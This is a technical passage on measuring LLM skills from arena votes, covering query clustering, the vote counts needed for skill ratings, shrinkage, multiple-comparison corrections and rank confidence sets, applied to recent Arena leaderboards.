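Evidence-Calibrated Clustering keeps a small number of skill profiles but learns from the results which prompts belong to each. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) argues that subject labels are a poor guide to ability. "Mathematics" includes both recalling a formula and writing a long proof, and a chemistry question may need the same kind of reasoning as the proof.

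Each group has its own Bradley–Terry strengths and a centre, which represents the typical text of its prompts. The centre is an average of embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For prompt q and group k, the method calculates a loss:

loss(q, k) = prediction error − λ × text similarity

The prediction error is the average negative log-probability that the group's strengths give to the recorded results on q. It is low when those strengths predict the right winners. The text similarity compares q with the group's centre, and λ sets its weight.

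A prompt can belong to several groups. Its share in group k is r_qk, and its shares add up to 1. The method looks for the shares, strengths and centres that minimise

Σ_q Σ_k r_qk × loss(q, k) − T × Σ_q H(r_q)

H is the entropy of a prompt's shares, which is highest when they are all equal. The constant T therefore controls how readily a prompt spreads over several groups. Starting from random shares, the method alternates between two steps:

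1. Keep the shares fixed. Move each centre to the weighted average of its prompts, and fit each group's Bradley–Terry model with the shares as weights.
2. Keep the groups fixed. Give each prompt new shares in proportion to e^(−loss/T).

Neither step can increase the total, so it settles at some value, though not necessarily the lowest possible one.

Suppose a prompt has a text similarity of 0.80 to one group and 0.78 to another, with the researchers' settings of λ = 3 and T = 0.1. On text alone, 65% of the prompt would go to the first group. The first group's strengths predict the prompt's results with an error of 0.70, and the second group's with an error of 0.50. The losses are therefore 0.70 − 2.40 = −1.70 and 0.50 − 2.34 = −1.84, so 80% of the prompt goes to the second group, because its lower error outweighs the small difference in text similarity.

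To predict the outcome on a new prompt, the method averages the groups' predicted win rates, weighted by the prompt's share in each group. If model A has a 60% chance of winning in each of two groups, it also has a 60% chance on a prompt split between them. Adding the two skill gaps instead would give 69%.

### How much the extra comparison contributes

Wu and colleagues tested the method on benchmark answers scored by automatic judges, not on arena votes. They measured how much it reduced prediction error on new prompts compared with a single ranking. On three question sets with subject labels, the reduction was on average 17.64 percentage points larger than the reduction from using a separate ranking for each subject. The subject rankings were barely better than the single ranking, and on one set they were worse.

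However, the method had information that the subject rankings lacked. For each new prompt, it also received the result of one comparison between two randomly chosen models on that prompt, and used it to work out the prompt's shares. Tests on three larger collections, with 30 groups, show how much this extra result matters. The figures are percentage reductions in prediction error.

| Groups based on | Known about the new prompt | SPROUT | RouterBench | Open LLM Leaderboard |
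|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | 10.45 | 6.84 | 0.66 |
| Text and results | Text | 11.55 | 8.25 | 1.25 |
| Text only | Text and one comparison | 13.98 | 8.39 | 1.82 |
| Text and results | Text and one comparison | 26.15 | 31.05 | 21.04 |

Groups learned from results outperformed text-based groups by only about one percentage point on average without the extra comparison, but by 18 points with it. The same comparison helped the text-based groups very little, so the learned groups seem to contain useful information. But it is hard to tell from a new prompt's wording which group it belongs to.

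Part of the large gain may also be almost automatic. Suppose 13 models answer a question and 7 of them get it right. If the extra comparison shows that one model was right and another wrong, it also determines the result of every other decisive comparison involving either model, which is 11 of the remaining 41. The method uses this information indirectly, by moving the prompt towards groups where the first model is strong and the second is weak. Those groups will tend to predict the 11 results correctly.

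To use the extra comparison, a router would also have to get answers from two other models and have a person or an automated judge compare them before choosing a model for a new prompt. That may be acceptable for an occasional difficult question, but it would slow down an ordinary chat.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small version of *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* on the same data. It predicted worse than a single ranking on two of the three collections, perhaps because there was too little data to train a whole language model.

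### Skills without names

A learned group is identified only by a number, unlike a tag, which has a meaning before anyone counts the votes. Wu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 describe what the prompts in each group had in common, and people checked the descriptions. One group of chemistry questions seemed to involve drawing conclusions from measurements, and another designing something under constraints. Both descriptions are plausible, but the method did not use them to form the groups. A language model can usually find something that a set of prompts shares, whether or not it explains why particular models win.

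The groups also depend on which models take part. If all the models are equally good at a skill, the results can't separate it from other skills. When new models join, the same prompts may divide differently, so a model's ratings in "group 7" may not be comparable from one year to the next. Named tags don't have this problem as long as the labelling rules stay the same.

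## How many votes does a skill rating need?

Dividing votes among skills, whether named or learned, leaves fewer votes for each rating. If 5% of prompts require a skill, its rating is based on a twentieth as many votes as the overall score, so its margin of error is about √20, or 4.5, times as wide. We can use the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how many votes a given margin requires.

### The margin of error for one gap

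Suppose A and B are nearly equal and meet in n votes. The share that A wins has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Converting a share into log-odds multiplies a small error by 1/(p(1 − p)), so the estimated gap in log-odds has a variance of

1 / (n × p(1 − p))

When p is close to ½, the variance is about 4/n, so the standard error is about 2/√n. After 100 votes, the standard error is 0.2, or 35 Elo points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so an interval of ±50 points needs 186 votes.

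A vote gives less information about the rating gap when one model is much stronger than the other. If A leads B by 400 points, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins, is 0.083 instead of the 0.25 of an even match, so reaching the same margin of error takes about three times as many votes.

Any one model takes part in only a minority of an arena's votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) approximates the variance of a model's rating as the inverse of the sum of p(1 − p) over that model's votes, where p is its predicted chance of winning. If each model takes part in v votes against near-equal opponents, p is about 1/2 and the variance is about 4/v. The gap between two models' ratings includes the errors of both, so its variance is about 8/v.

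| 95% margin for a gap | Votes if only two models compete | Votes per model if many compete | Votes per model on all prompts, if 5% carry the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50 points | 186 | 370 | 7,400 |
| ±30 points | 515 | 1,030 | 21,000 |
| ±20 points | 1,160 | 2,300 | 46,000 |
| ±10 points | 4,640 | 9,300 | 185,000 |

Each vote counts toward two models' ratings, so an arena with 50 models would need about 1.2 million votes to rate them on such a skill with margins of ±20 points.

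Even with that many votes, a 20-point lead would often go undetected. If A's true lead is exactly 20 points, the estimate falls below 20 half the time, and the interval then includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting the lead requires about twice as many votes, or 4,700 tagged votes per model.

Public datasets are much smaller. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) used 81,150 Arena votes on 30 models, with each vote assigned to one of ten categories. The average of 541 votes per model and category gives a margin of about ±41 points. Thin data also affect the live site. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have held any rank from 1 to 29.

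### Is the lead larger on one skill than on another?

Testing whether A's lead is larger in mathematics than in coding takes more votes than testing which model is better at mathematics, because it involves subtracting one estimated gap from another, and both have errors. With v votes per model on each skill, the variance of the difference is 8/v + 8/v = 16/v, so the same margin of error takes twice as many votes per skill. A margin of ±20 points takes about 4,600 votes per model on each skill, or about 93,000 per model across all prompts if each tag appears on 5% of them.

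A clear lead in one skill and an unclear lead in another do not establish that a model is particularly strong in the first. Suppose A leads B by 60 points in mathematics and by 10 in coding, each with a margin of ±41. Only the mathematics lead is clear, but the difference between the leads is 50 points with a margin of ±59, so the two leads could well be equal.

### What the formula assumes

These counts assume independent votes, balanced pairings, uncorrelated tags and no ties. If a third of votes are ties and are excluded from the fit, getting 2,300 usable votes requires about 3,500 votes in total.

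Votes from one conversation are not independent. If a visitor judges three turns between the same two models and any two of the results have a correlation of 0.5, the three votes contain as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. Public Arena data don't identify voters (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*), so we can't measure how often the same person votes.

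Unbalanced pairings also increase the number of votes needed. Without Arena's inverse weighting, the pairs shown most often could distort the ranking however many votes came in, as Sargent and colleagues point out. But the weighting gives the few votes on rare pairs a large influence. Suppose half the pairs receive 90% of the votes and the other half 10%, spread evenly over the models. After weighting, the votes are only 36% as informative as the same number in a balanced design, so the arena needs 2.8 times as many.

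The third assumption concerns the joint fit, which has to separate skills that occur on the same prompts. If the mathematics and coding tags have correlation r, the variance of each tag's coefficient is multiplied by 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.7 about doubles the votes needed, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies them by about five.

### Models that never meet

Real votes sometimes lack the comparisons needed to rank models on a skill. In Moondra and colleagues' data, the votes on creative writing in Italian included a win for Llama 4 Maverick over GPT-4.1 mini and one for o3 over an experimental Amazon Nova model. Neither model in the first pair was compared with either model in the second, yet the fit ranked all four, with Llama first and o3 second. If no other models connect the two pairs, the ranking of one pair relative to the other comes from the software's starting values or its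 prior, not from the votes.

Missing links are common in small groups of votes. Moondra and colleagues ranked 52 models using groups with as few as 50 votes, but linking 52 models takes at least 51. With 50 random pairings, about seven of the models would not appear. We calculate that about 180 random pairings would give a 95% chance of linking all 52.

Even linked models may have no usable rating. A model that has won every vote has no best-fitting strength, because a higher strength always makes its record more probable. A model with three votes, each against an equally good opponent, has a one-in-four chance of winning them all or losing them all. A prior keeps the rating finite, but then largely determines it.

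### Score spreads that come from chance

Small groups also make models look more different than they are. If 52 models are equally good at a skill, their estimated ratings still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(4/v). The gap between the highest and lowest ratings is typically 4.5 standard deviations.

| Votes per model | Votes in the group | Typical gap between first and last |
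|---|---|---|
| 20 | 520 | 350 points |
| 100 | 2,600 | 160 points |
| 400 | 10,400 | 80 points |
| 2,300 | 60,000 | 30 points |

Ratings for a rare skill can therefore spread over hundreds of points even when the models are equally good at it. With 50 votes among 52 models, the approximation breaks down, and the spread depends mostly on when the fitting software stops iterating.

This matters for one of Moondra and colleagues' main results, that score spreads were about a hundred times as large within languages as in the overall ranking. They took this as a sign that people who share a language agree about the models. But dividing the votes into 116 languages, and then by task, produces many small groups, where large spreads are expected even without such agreement. The language groups also had larger spreads than random groups of votes, which would be good evidence if the random groups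 were equally small.

The team also found that the language rankings predicted votes better, but it tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. A ranking with almost as many strengths as votes can match nearly all of those votes and still fail to predict new ones. Language may well matter, but predicting votes left out of the fit would be a better test.

### Hundreds of comparisons at once

Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing each pair on ten skills takes 450 comparisons. If all ten models were equally good at every skill, about 22 of the 95% intervals would still show a difference by chance. Anyone who searches a skill chart for the largest gaps is likely to find these false differences.

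The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so that the chance of even one false difference in the whole chart is at most 5%. For 450 comparisons, each interval must extend 3.87 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Keeping it within ±20 points then takes about 9,000 votes per model and skill instead of 2,300.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. With a 5% limit, a chart with 40 reported differences might contain two false ones. *What Wins a Vote?* uses this limit and applies the procedure separately to each family of tests, such as those for the five main formatting features or for the changes in the models' ratings.

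Li and colleagues give every vote a random weight, calculate how far these weights move each gap relative to its standard error, and record the largest movement. They repeat this many times and replace 1.96 with the value that the largest movement exceeds only 5% of the time. This value is usually smaller than Bonferroni's because many gaps share votes and so tend to move together. Avelar Menendez and colleagues also construct intervals that hold for all gaps at once.

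The intervals must be wider when they have to cover more comparisons at once. Comparing one of the 30 models with all the others involves 29 rating gaps in one category and 290 across all ten. Someone choosing a model for legal work in French could pick a single comparison before looking at the data, and would then need no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A few votes can decide which model ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two of 57,477 historical Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

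The team chose which votes to remove by estimating how much each one affected the gap between two models. It removed the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again to confirm the change. Both removed votes were surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Suppose a model with 5,000 votes loses a comparison it had an 80% chance of winning. By the formulas above, removing that loss raises its rating by 4 × 0.8 / 5,000 in log-odds, or 0.11 Elo points. Removing two such votes can change the order of two models only if their ratings are within a fraction of a point of each other. The margin of error for the gap is about ±14 points, so the two models in this result were effectively tied.

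Other rankings were harder to change. Changing the top model took 61 of 24,469 votes in Search Arena and 92 of 3,355 human votes in MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to test particular abilities. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert judges and carefully designed questions, but the size of the lead also matters. The professional basketball ranking was nearly as sensitive as Chatbot Arena's, since 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

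Margins of error help, but they don't remove the problem. On several datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted how many votes they had to remove, add or reverse to make one model overtake another. Making it overtake by enough that the models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average, but on some datasets this still meant changing at most 5% of the votes.

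Each vote matters more in a skill rating because fewer votes count toward it. If only 250 of the model's 5,000 votes are tagged as coding, the same surprising loss lowers its coding rating by 2.2 points instead of 0.11.

### Shrinking skill ratings towards the overall score

When a skill has few votes, the overall score is often a better guide to it than the skill's own leaderboard. Shrinkage combines the two. Suppose a model has an overall rating of 1200, based on so many votes that we can treat it as exact, and a rating of 1290 from coding votes alone. Across models, true coding ratings differ from overall ratings with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the coding rating has a standard error of s points, the best estimate keeps this share of the 90-point difference:

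30² / (30² + s²)

| Coding votes | Standard error | Share kept | Coding rating after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78 | 13% | 1212 |
| 100 | 35 | 43% | 1238 |
| 500 | 16 | 79% | 1271 |
| 2,300 | 7 | 94% | 1285 |

We can estimate the 30 points from the votes. If coding ratings based on 100 votes each differ from the overall ratings with a standard deviation of 46 points, that spread includes chance variation, which alone would have a standard deviation of 35. Variances add, so the true differences have a standard deviation of √(46² − 35²), or about 30.

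With 100 votes, shrinkage reduces the margin of error for the coding rating from ±68 points to ±45. Like the prior in Polyrating, it also biases ratings against specialists. A model that is 90 points better at coding will appear only 38 points better on average, and a chart of skills with few votes will look flat whether or not the models differ. Readers need to see the vote counts too, or they may mistake a lack of data for a lack of specialisation.

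Another way to share information between skills is to assume, as Li and colleagues do, that three underlying abilities, combined in different proportions, account for a model's ratings in all ten categories. A model that does well in several related categories then gets a higher estimate in the others, even if its overall score is ordinary.

To test how many votes a skill rating needs, researchers fitted rankings to random subsets of the Arena votes and checked which models came in the top five of each category. The error is zero when the top five are exactly right.

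| Votes used | Separate fits | Shared abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 0.654 | 0.577 |
| 8,115 | 0.427 | 0.364 |
| 16,230 | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| 40,575 | 0.198 | 0.221 |

Sharing helped when votes were scarce and did slight harm when there were many. The top five treated as correct came from separate fits to all the votes. Half of those votes were already in the last row's subset, so that comparison favours separate fits. But the researchers chose the number of abilities using the full data, which favours their own method. The benefit with few votes is convincing, but the point at which it disappears is uncertain.

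### Starting from earlier ratings

An arena could start a new version of a model from its predecessor's skill ratings. Earlier estimates helped most with the French medical students' first answers, but there seems to be no published test of this approach for AI models.

How many votes an old version's rating would save depends on how much models change between versions. The two versions of GPT-4 that LMSYS rated separately were 49 points apart. If differences of that size are typical, the old rating is only about as informative as 50 votes on the new version, because a rating based on 50 votes has the same standard error. Giving the old rating more weight would hide real progress or decline.

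Another AI model can also provide a starting value. Kargi and Salinas had language models grade pairs of answers on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. When they turned the difference in grades into a probability of winning, instead of counting every small difference as a full win, the ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 17.9 points across 55 models, each rated as if it were new. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22, so such a rating is worth roughly 240 human votes. It would have half the weight in the combined estimate after 240 human votes and less than a tenth after 2,300. These are overall ratings, and the errors for a single skill could be larger.

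Sargent and colleagues keep using the AI judge after the human votes arrive. Their method averages the judge's predictions over many prompts without human votes, then corrects the result by the average difference between people and the judge on prompts that have both. If the judge's predictions don't help, the method reduces their weight towards zero.

The saving depends on how closely the judge's predictions follow the human votes. If their correlation is ρ and unrated prompts are unlimited, the judge reduces the number of human votes needed by a fraction of about ρ². Kargi and Salinas's judges agreed with people on 72–78% of the comparisons where both named a winner, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 and a saving of about a quarter. A better judge would save more. Using the judge to avoid expensive comparisons can also save more, and in simulations Sargent and colleagues reduced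 costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

### Sending more votes to thin skills

Since visitors write the prompts, the easiest way to reduce the number of votes needed is to choose better pairs of models. To compare only models A and B, 186 direct votes give a margin of ±50 points. In a balanced design with many models, the same margin takes about 740 votes that include A or B.

In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) developed a method that chooses pairs of models to compare on each type of prompt according to how uncertain their results are. They tested it by replaying old votes one at a time. On MT-bench, 100 votes chosen this way predicted the preferred model with nearly 80% accuracy, while 100 votes on random pairs did little better than guessing. The method also helped on 33,000 older Chatbot Arena votes.

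On newer Arena votes, with five strong models and 300 votes, how the pairs were chosen made no difference, and neither approach predicted much better than chance. Roy and colleagues suggest that the models were too similar and the categories too broad. But 300 votes spread over eight categories give each model only about 15 votes per category, so the margin of error is roughly ±220 points. With so few votes, ordinary differences between the models could not have been detected whichever pairs were chosen.

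To get more votes on a rare skill, an arena needs more prompts that require it. Suppose ordinary traffic brings 10,000 votes per model, of which 500 are on the skill. Reaching 2,300 takes another 1,800 per model, or 45,000 extra votes for 50 models, since each vote counts for two models. Getting as many from ordinary traffic would take about a million extra votes. But the arena would probably have to pay people to write the targeted prompts and judge the answers, and their prompts may differ from those of ordinary visitors. Unless the fit gives the extra votes less weight, they will also change the overall score by changing the mix of subjects.

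Choosing the most informative prompts could reduce the number further. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a language model to help choose prompts and a statistical test to settle each comparison. Its experiments suggest that this can make comparisons more efficient, but it is still unknown how errors in the predicted preferences affect the number of comparisons needed.

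## What do skill ratings show in real arena votes?

Arena's own leaderboards use far more votes than any public dataset. Each category leaderboard is a separate fit to the votes with one tag, so its ratings also reflect other skills that those prompts need. Even so, these leaderboards are the best place to check whether the leading models rank differently on different skills.

### The leading models in November 2026

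On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models using 9.2 million votes. A third of those votes were on software and IT prompts, 16% on creative writing and 8% on mathematics. The table shows the ten models with the highest overall scores, alongside their results on Arena's software leaderboard. Google makes the Gemini models, Meta makes Muse and Anthropic makes Claude.

| Model | Overall | Software and IT |
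|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1527 | 1st, 1549 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd, 1520 | 2nd, 1548 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd, 1512 | 4th, 1541 |
| Muse Wonder | 4th, 1512 | 3rd, 1545 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th, 1507 | 9th, 1534 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6th, 1504 | 6th, 1538 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 7th, 1503 | 7th, 1537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th, 1502 | below 15th |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9th, 1502 | below 15th |
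| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10th, 1501 | 5th, 1540 |

The software scores are higher than the overall scores, but each leaderboard has its own zero point, so we can compare only the gaps between models. The same four models lead both lists, and 11 of the overall top 15 are also in the top 15 for software. Further down, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 6 points overall but trails it by 6 in software.

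Other categories have different leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth overall but first on Arena's creative-writing leaderboard, 4 points ahead of the next model. On the mathematics leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon has overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon and is first by 7 points.

### Are these changes larger than chance?

The *Chatbot Arena* page (2026) on the website LLM Reference lists the overall scores and margins of error that Arena published in October. On 22 October, Argon had 1517 ± 7 points, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1509 ± 7, Muse Wonder had 1509 ± 8 and Claude Fable 5 had 1503 ± 4. Argon's interval overlaps those of Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder but not that of Fable 5. Carbon joined the leaderboard later that month with 1528 ± 9 points, and its interval overlaps Argon's.

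Arena also has a version of the leaderboard without ties, which lists the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. The models in 4th, 5th and 6th place could each be anywhere from 3rd to 11th, and the model in 10th place could be anywhere from 4th to 20th.

To test whether a model does better in a category than overall, we need the margin of error for the difference between its lead in that category and its overall lead. If the category contains a share f of the votes, this margin is about √((1 − f)/f) times the margin for the overall lead. That factor is 1.4 for software, 2.3 for creative writing and 3.4 for mathematics.

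Argon's margin of ±7 is based on about 10,000 votes. The margins in the last column are calculated as if every model listed had that many votes, split across the categories in the same proportions as all votes. The overall gap for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is from late October, and the other scores are from November.

| Models compared | Category | Overall lead of the first model | Its lead in the category | Change | Margin |
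|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Software | −6 | +6 | 12 | ±13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon | Software | −48 | −18 | 30 | ±13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon | Creative writing | −25 | at least +4 | at least 29 | ±21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon | Mathematics | −7 | at least +7 | at least 14 | ±32 |

GPT-6.1 Sol seems relatively stronger in software, and Claude Fable 5.2 in creative writing. The other two changes could easily be due to chance. Sargent and colleagues found that October's top mathematics model could have held any rank from 1 to 29, which is another reason for caution.

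We also picked these four comparisons, out of several hundred possible ones, because they looked striking. Correcting for that would roughly double the margins of error. Of the four, only the change for GPT-6.1 Sol would still clearly exceed its margin, and only if both models had reached 10,000 votes by then. Carbon had 4,403 votes in October.

We estimate from the published ranks that the overall and software rankings have a correlation of about 0.99 across the whole leaderboard. The correlation is high partly because a third of the overall votes are software votes, and partly because the leaderboard includes chatbots from 2023 that are hundreds of points behind the leaders on everything. Models in the middle can still rank quite differently in software than they do overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th overall and 132nd in software, while Kimi K2.5 was 121st overall and 82nd in software.

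Arena found a similar pattern in 2024. According to its *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, the rankings for coding, mathematics and hard prompts resembled one another more than they resembled the creative-writing ranking. All the correlations between rankings were fairly high, and the differences between categories were "on the smaller side, although not insignificant". OpenAI's o1-mini did well on mathematics and poorly on creative writing, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did very well on creative writing and poorly on coding.

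### Narrower kinds of prompt

A category as broad as software could hide larger differences between narrower tasks. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, looked for such differences in 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt's topic, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 400 groups. The researchers then used a stronger language model and their own judgement to arrange the groups into 53 categories.

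They ranked the models by win rate in each category, leaving out ties. They then compared each ranking with the overall ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
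| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Some disagreement would appear even if the categories made no difference. If the votes were divided evenly, each model would have about 70 decisive votes per category. We estimate that chance alone would then reduce the correlation to between 0.85 and 0.9. It would fall to 0.60 only in a very small category, with about 15 votes per model.

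The data processing results also suggest a real difference. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Chance errors would probably not favour several models from the same company. Jung and colleagues used a language model to generate explanations for why the winning answers had won, and its explanation for Claude was correctness and precision on structured data. That is plausible, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation even when the real cause is different.

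The clearest specialist was MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It won 138 of its 168 decisive votes on mathematics, or 82%. Jung and colleagues found that this was more than eight standard errors above its win rate in all other categories, which implies that it won only about half of its votes elsewhere. Even among the 2,809 such comparisons for 53 models and 53 categories, a difference of about 4.3 standard errors would be unlikely to arise by chance.

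MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics. Mathematics made up a small part of its votes, so its extra wins there raised its overall win rate by only one or two percentage points. Its strength in mathematics doesn't seem to extend to programming, since it ranked 214th on both the overall and the software leaderboards in November 2026.

Unlike Bradley–Terry ratings, win rates depend on which opponents a model faced. Differences in opponents are unlikely to explain a gap as large as MiniMax-M1's, but they could affect smaller ones.

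Rankings in small categories are less reliable. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on these than it did overall, the largest drop of any model. But each model had only about 30 or 40 decisive votes on these prompts, so the margin of error on its rating was well over 100 Elo points. With margins that wide, a drop of this size for one of the 53 models is not surprising.

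### What a win in mathematics means

Jung and colleagues also checked whether voters preferred correct answers. They took the mathematics prompts that had one definite answer and used two language models to grade both responses. The models' grades matched on 2,143 prompts. Both responses were correct for 67% of these prompts, and exactly one was correct for 23%.

When only one response was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters picked a winner 56% of the time, and the winning responses tended to be concise, detailed or clearly structured. MiniMax-M1 ranked first in the votes but fourth in accuracy.

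A mathematics rating from arena votes therefore measures how well a model explains its answers as well as whether they are correct. This may suit someone who wants a tutor, but the rating is less useful for choosing a model to run calculations that nobody will read.

Some votes are close to random. Over 1,000 prompts were only a greeting such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner for 79% of them. Random votes shrink the gaps between models' ratings, so a category with many random votes will have smaller gaps than one with careful voters, even if the models differ equally in both.

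### How to put a margin on a rank

The studies so far compared single ranks. A model can be third in the estimates and still have a fair chance of being first or eighth, because small errors in several ratings can move it past several rivals. Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculate the full range of ranks that the votes allow, using their contextual Bradley–Terry model. For a given kind of prompt and a given model A, the calculation has four steps:

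1. Estimate the gap in strength between A and each other model on that kind of prompt, with its standard error. The standard errors come from refitting the model to resampled votes.
2. Find a multiplier large enough for all of A's intervals to be right together 95% of the time. With nine rivals, it is at most about 2.8, compared with 1.96 for a single comparison.
3. Extend each gap by that many standard errors in both directions. If the interval excludes zero, one model is clearly better on that kind of prompt.
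4. Count the models that are clearly better than A and those that are clearly worse. The best possible rank for A is one more than the number of clearly better models, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

If two of model A's nine rivals are clearly better, three are clearly worse and four are too close to call, A's rank is between 3 and 7, written [3,7]. The method doesn't arbitrarily order models that are too close to call, so a model with little evidence gets a wide range.

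A range of this kind, called a marginal confidence set, has a 95% chance of containing one model's true rank. Simultaneous confidence sets have a 95% chance of containing the true ranks of all the models at once. They are wider because they allow for errors in all 45 pairs of models.

### Ten models and ten tags

Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten models and ten tags, using the same public release of Arena votes as Jung and colleagues. The table shows five of the tags and five of the models. The first number is the estimated rank on a prompt with only that tag, and the brackets give its 95% marginal set.

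| Model | Code | Mathematics | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 [1,4] | 3 [1,7] | 3 [2,7] | 3 [2,9] | 3 [1,8] |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 [1,8] | 4 [1,7] | 7 [2,9] | 5 [2,9] | 4 [1,8] |
| Grok-4 | 5 [3,8] | 2 [1,7] | 1 [1,2] | 1 [1,1] | 9 [6,10] |
| Qwen-Max | 1 [1,4] | 1 [1,7] | 4 [2,9] | 10 [6,10] | 2 [1,8] |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 [9,10] | 9 [7,10] | 10 [10,10] | 8 [2,10] | 8 [1,10] |

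Most of the ranges are too wide to be very useful. Across the ten models and ten tags, the average range contains 6.75 of the ten possible ranks, and 77 of the 100 ranges contain at least six. Only two ranges contain a single rank, with Grok-4 first on specificity and Amazon Nova Pro last on creativity.

Only two of the ten models have ranks that clearly differ between two tags, meaning that their ranges don't overlap. Grok-4, from xAI, is first on specificity but no better than sixth on problem solving. Qwen-Max, from Alibaba, is among the top four on code but no better than sixth on specificity. The other eight may be specialists too, but the votes aren't enough to show it.

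Even these two results call for some caution, because the marginal sets are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Each set has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rank, so about five of the 100 could be wrong. Correcting for every pair of models on every tag would make the underlying intervals about 40% wider.

The analysis also used far fewer votes than the 140,000 in the release, because a vote counted only if both models were among the ten chosen. Those ten form 45 of the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 models. If every pair had been equally common, about 3,000 decisive votes would remain to estimate 99 free coefficients. The actual number may be higher, because the researchers chose widely used models and counted each turn of a conversation separately, but the small number of votes explains why most of the ranges are wide.

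Grok-4 probably had fewer votes than most models because it came out on 9 July 2025, near the end of Arena's data collection, which ran from April to July. The formula for the intervals assumes large samples, and Grok-4's result, the most striking in the study, is among those least likely to meet that assumption.

### Prompts with one tag and prompts with six

The single-tag ranks also apply to prompts that may be rare. The "specificity" rank, for example, is for prompts that have the specificity tag and none of the other nine. Avelar Menendez and colleagues note that real prompts typically have several tags, but they don't report how many have only one.

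The number may be small for some tags. Seven of the ten, including specificity, problem solving and technical accuracy, come from the checklist that Arena uses to identify hard prompts, and a demanding question will often meet several of these criteria at once. If few prompts have only the specificity tag, Grok-4's first place in specificity is inferred mainly from prompts that also have other tags.

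The researchers therefore also ranked the models on two combinations of tags. Complex coding combines code, complexity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real-world use and technical accuracy. The creative combination consists of creativity, creative writing, real-world use and specificity, although the results caption lists only the first two.

| Model | Complex coding | Creative tasks |
|---|---|---|
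| Grok-4 | 10 [10,10] | 1 [1,1] |
| Qwen-Max | 2 [1,3] | 9 [4,10] |

These ranges are much narrower, and the two models differ more. But Grok-4's last place on complex coding is surprising, because it ranks 5th, 3rd, 1st, 9th, 9th and 6th on the six tags taken separately.

Adding the coefficients together can produce such a result. Suppose an AI model has a general strength of 0.3, and each of six tags lowers it by 0.2. On a prompt with any one of the tags, its strength is 0.1, which is above average. On a prompt with all six, it is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, which is far below average. The confidence sets allow for chance in the votes but not for the possibility that the tags' effects aren't additive.

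Arena's later software leaderboard, from November 2026, gives a rough check. The July 2025 version of Grok-4 was 187th, well ahead of Gemma 3 27B (240th) and Amazon Nova Pro (296th), both among the study's ten models. It was also ahead of Qwen2.5-Max (221st), which appears to be the study's Qwen-Max. The two rankings need not agree exactly, because software prompts are generally easier than prompts with all six tags and Arena adjusts for style. Still, if Grok-4 were clearly the worst of the ten at complex coding, it should not be so far ahead of several of the others on software.

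The simplest test would be to fit an ordinary leaderboard to only the votes that have all six tags. If Grok-4 still came last, the weakness in the contextual model's ratings would be real. If not, the model would need the extra terms for combinations of tags that Dekoninck and colleagues proposed.

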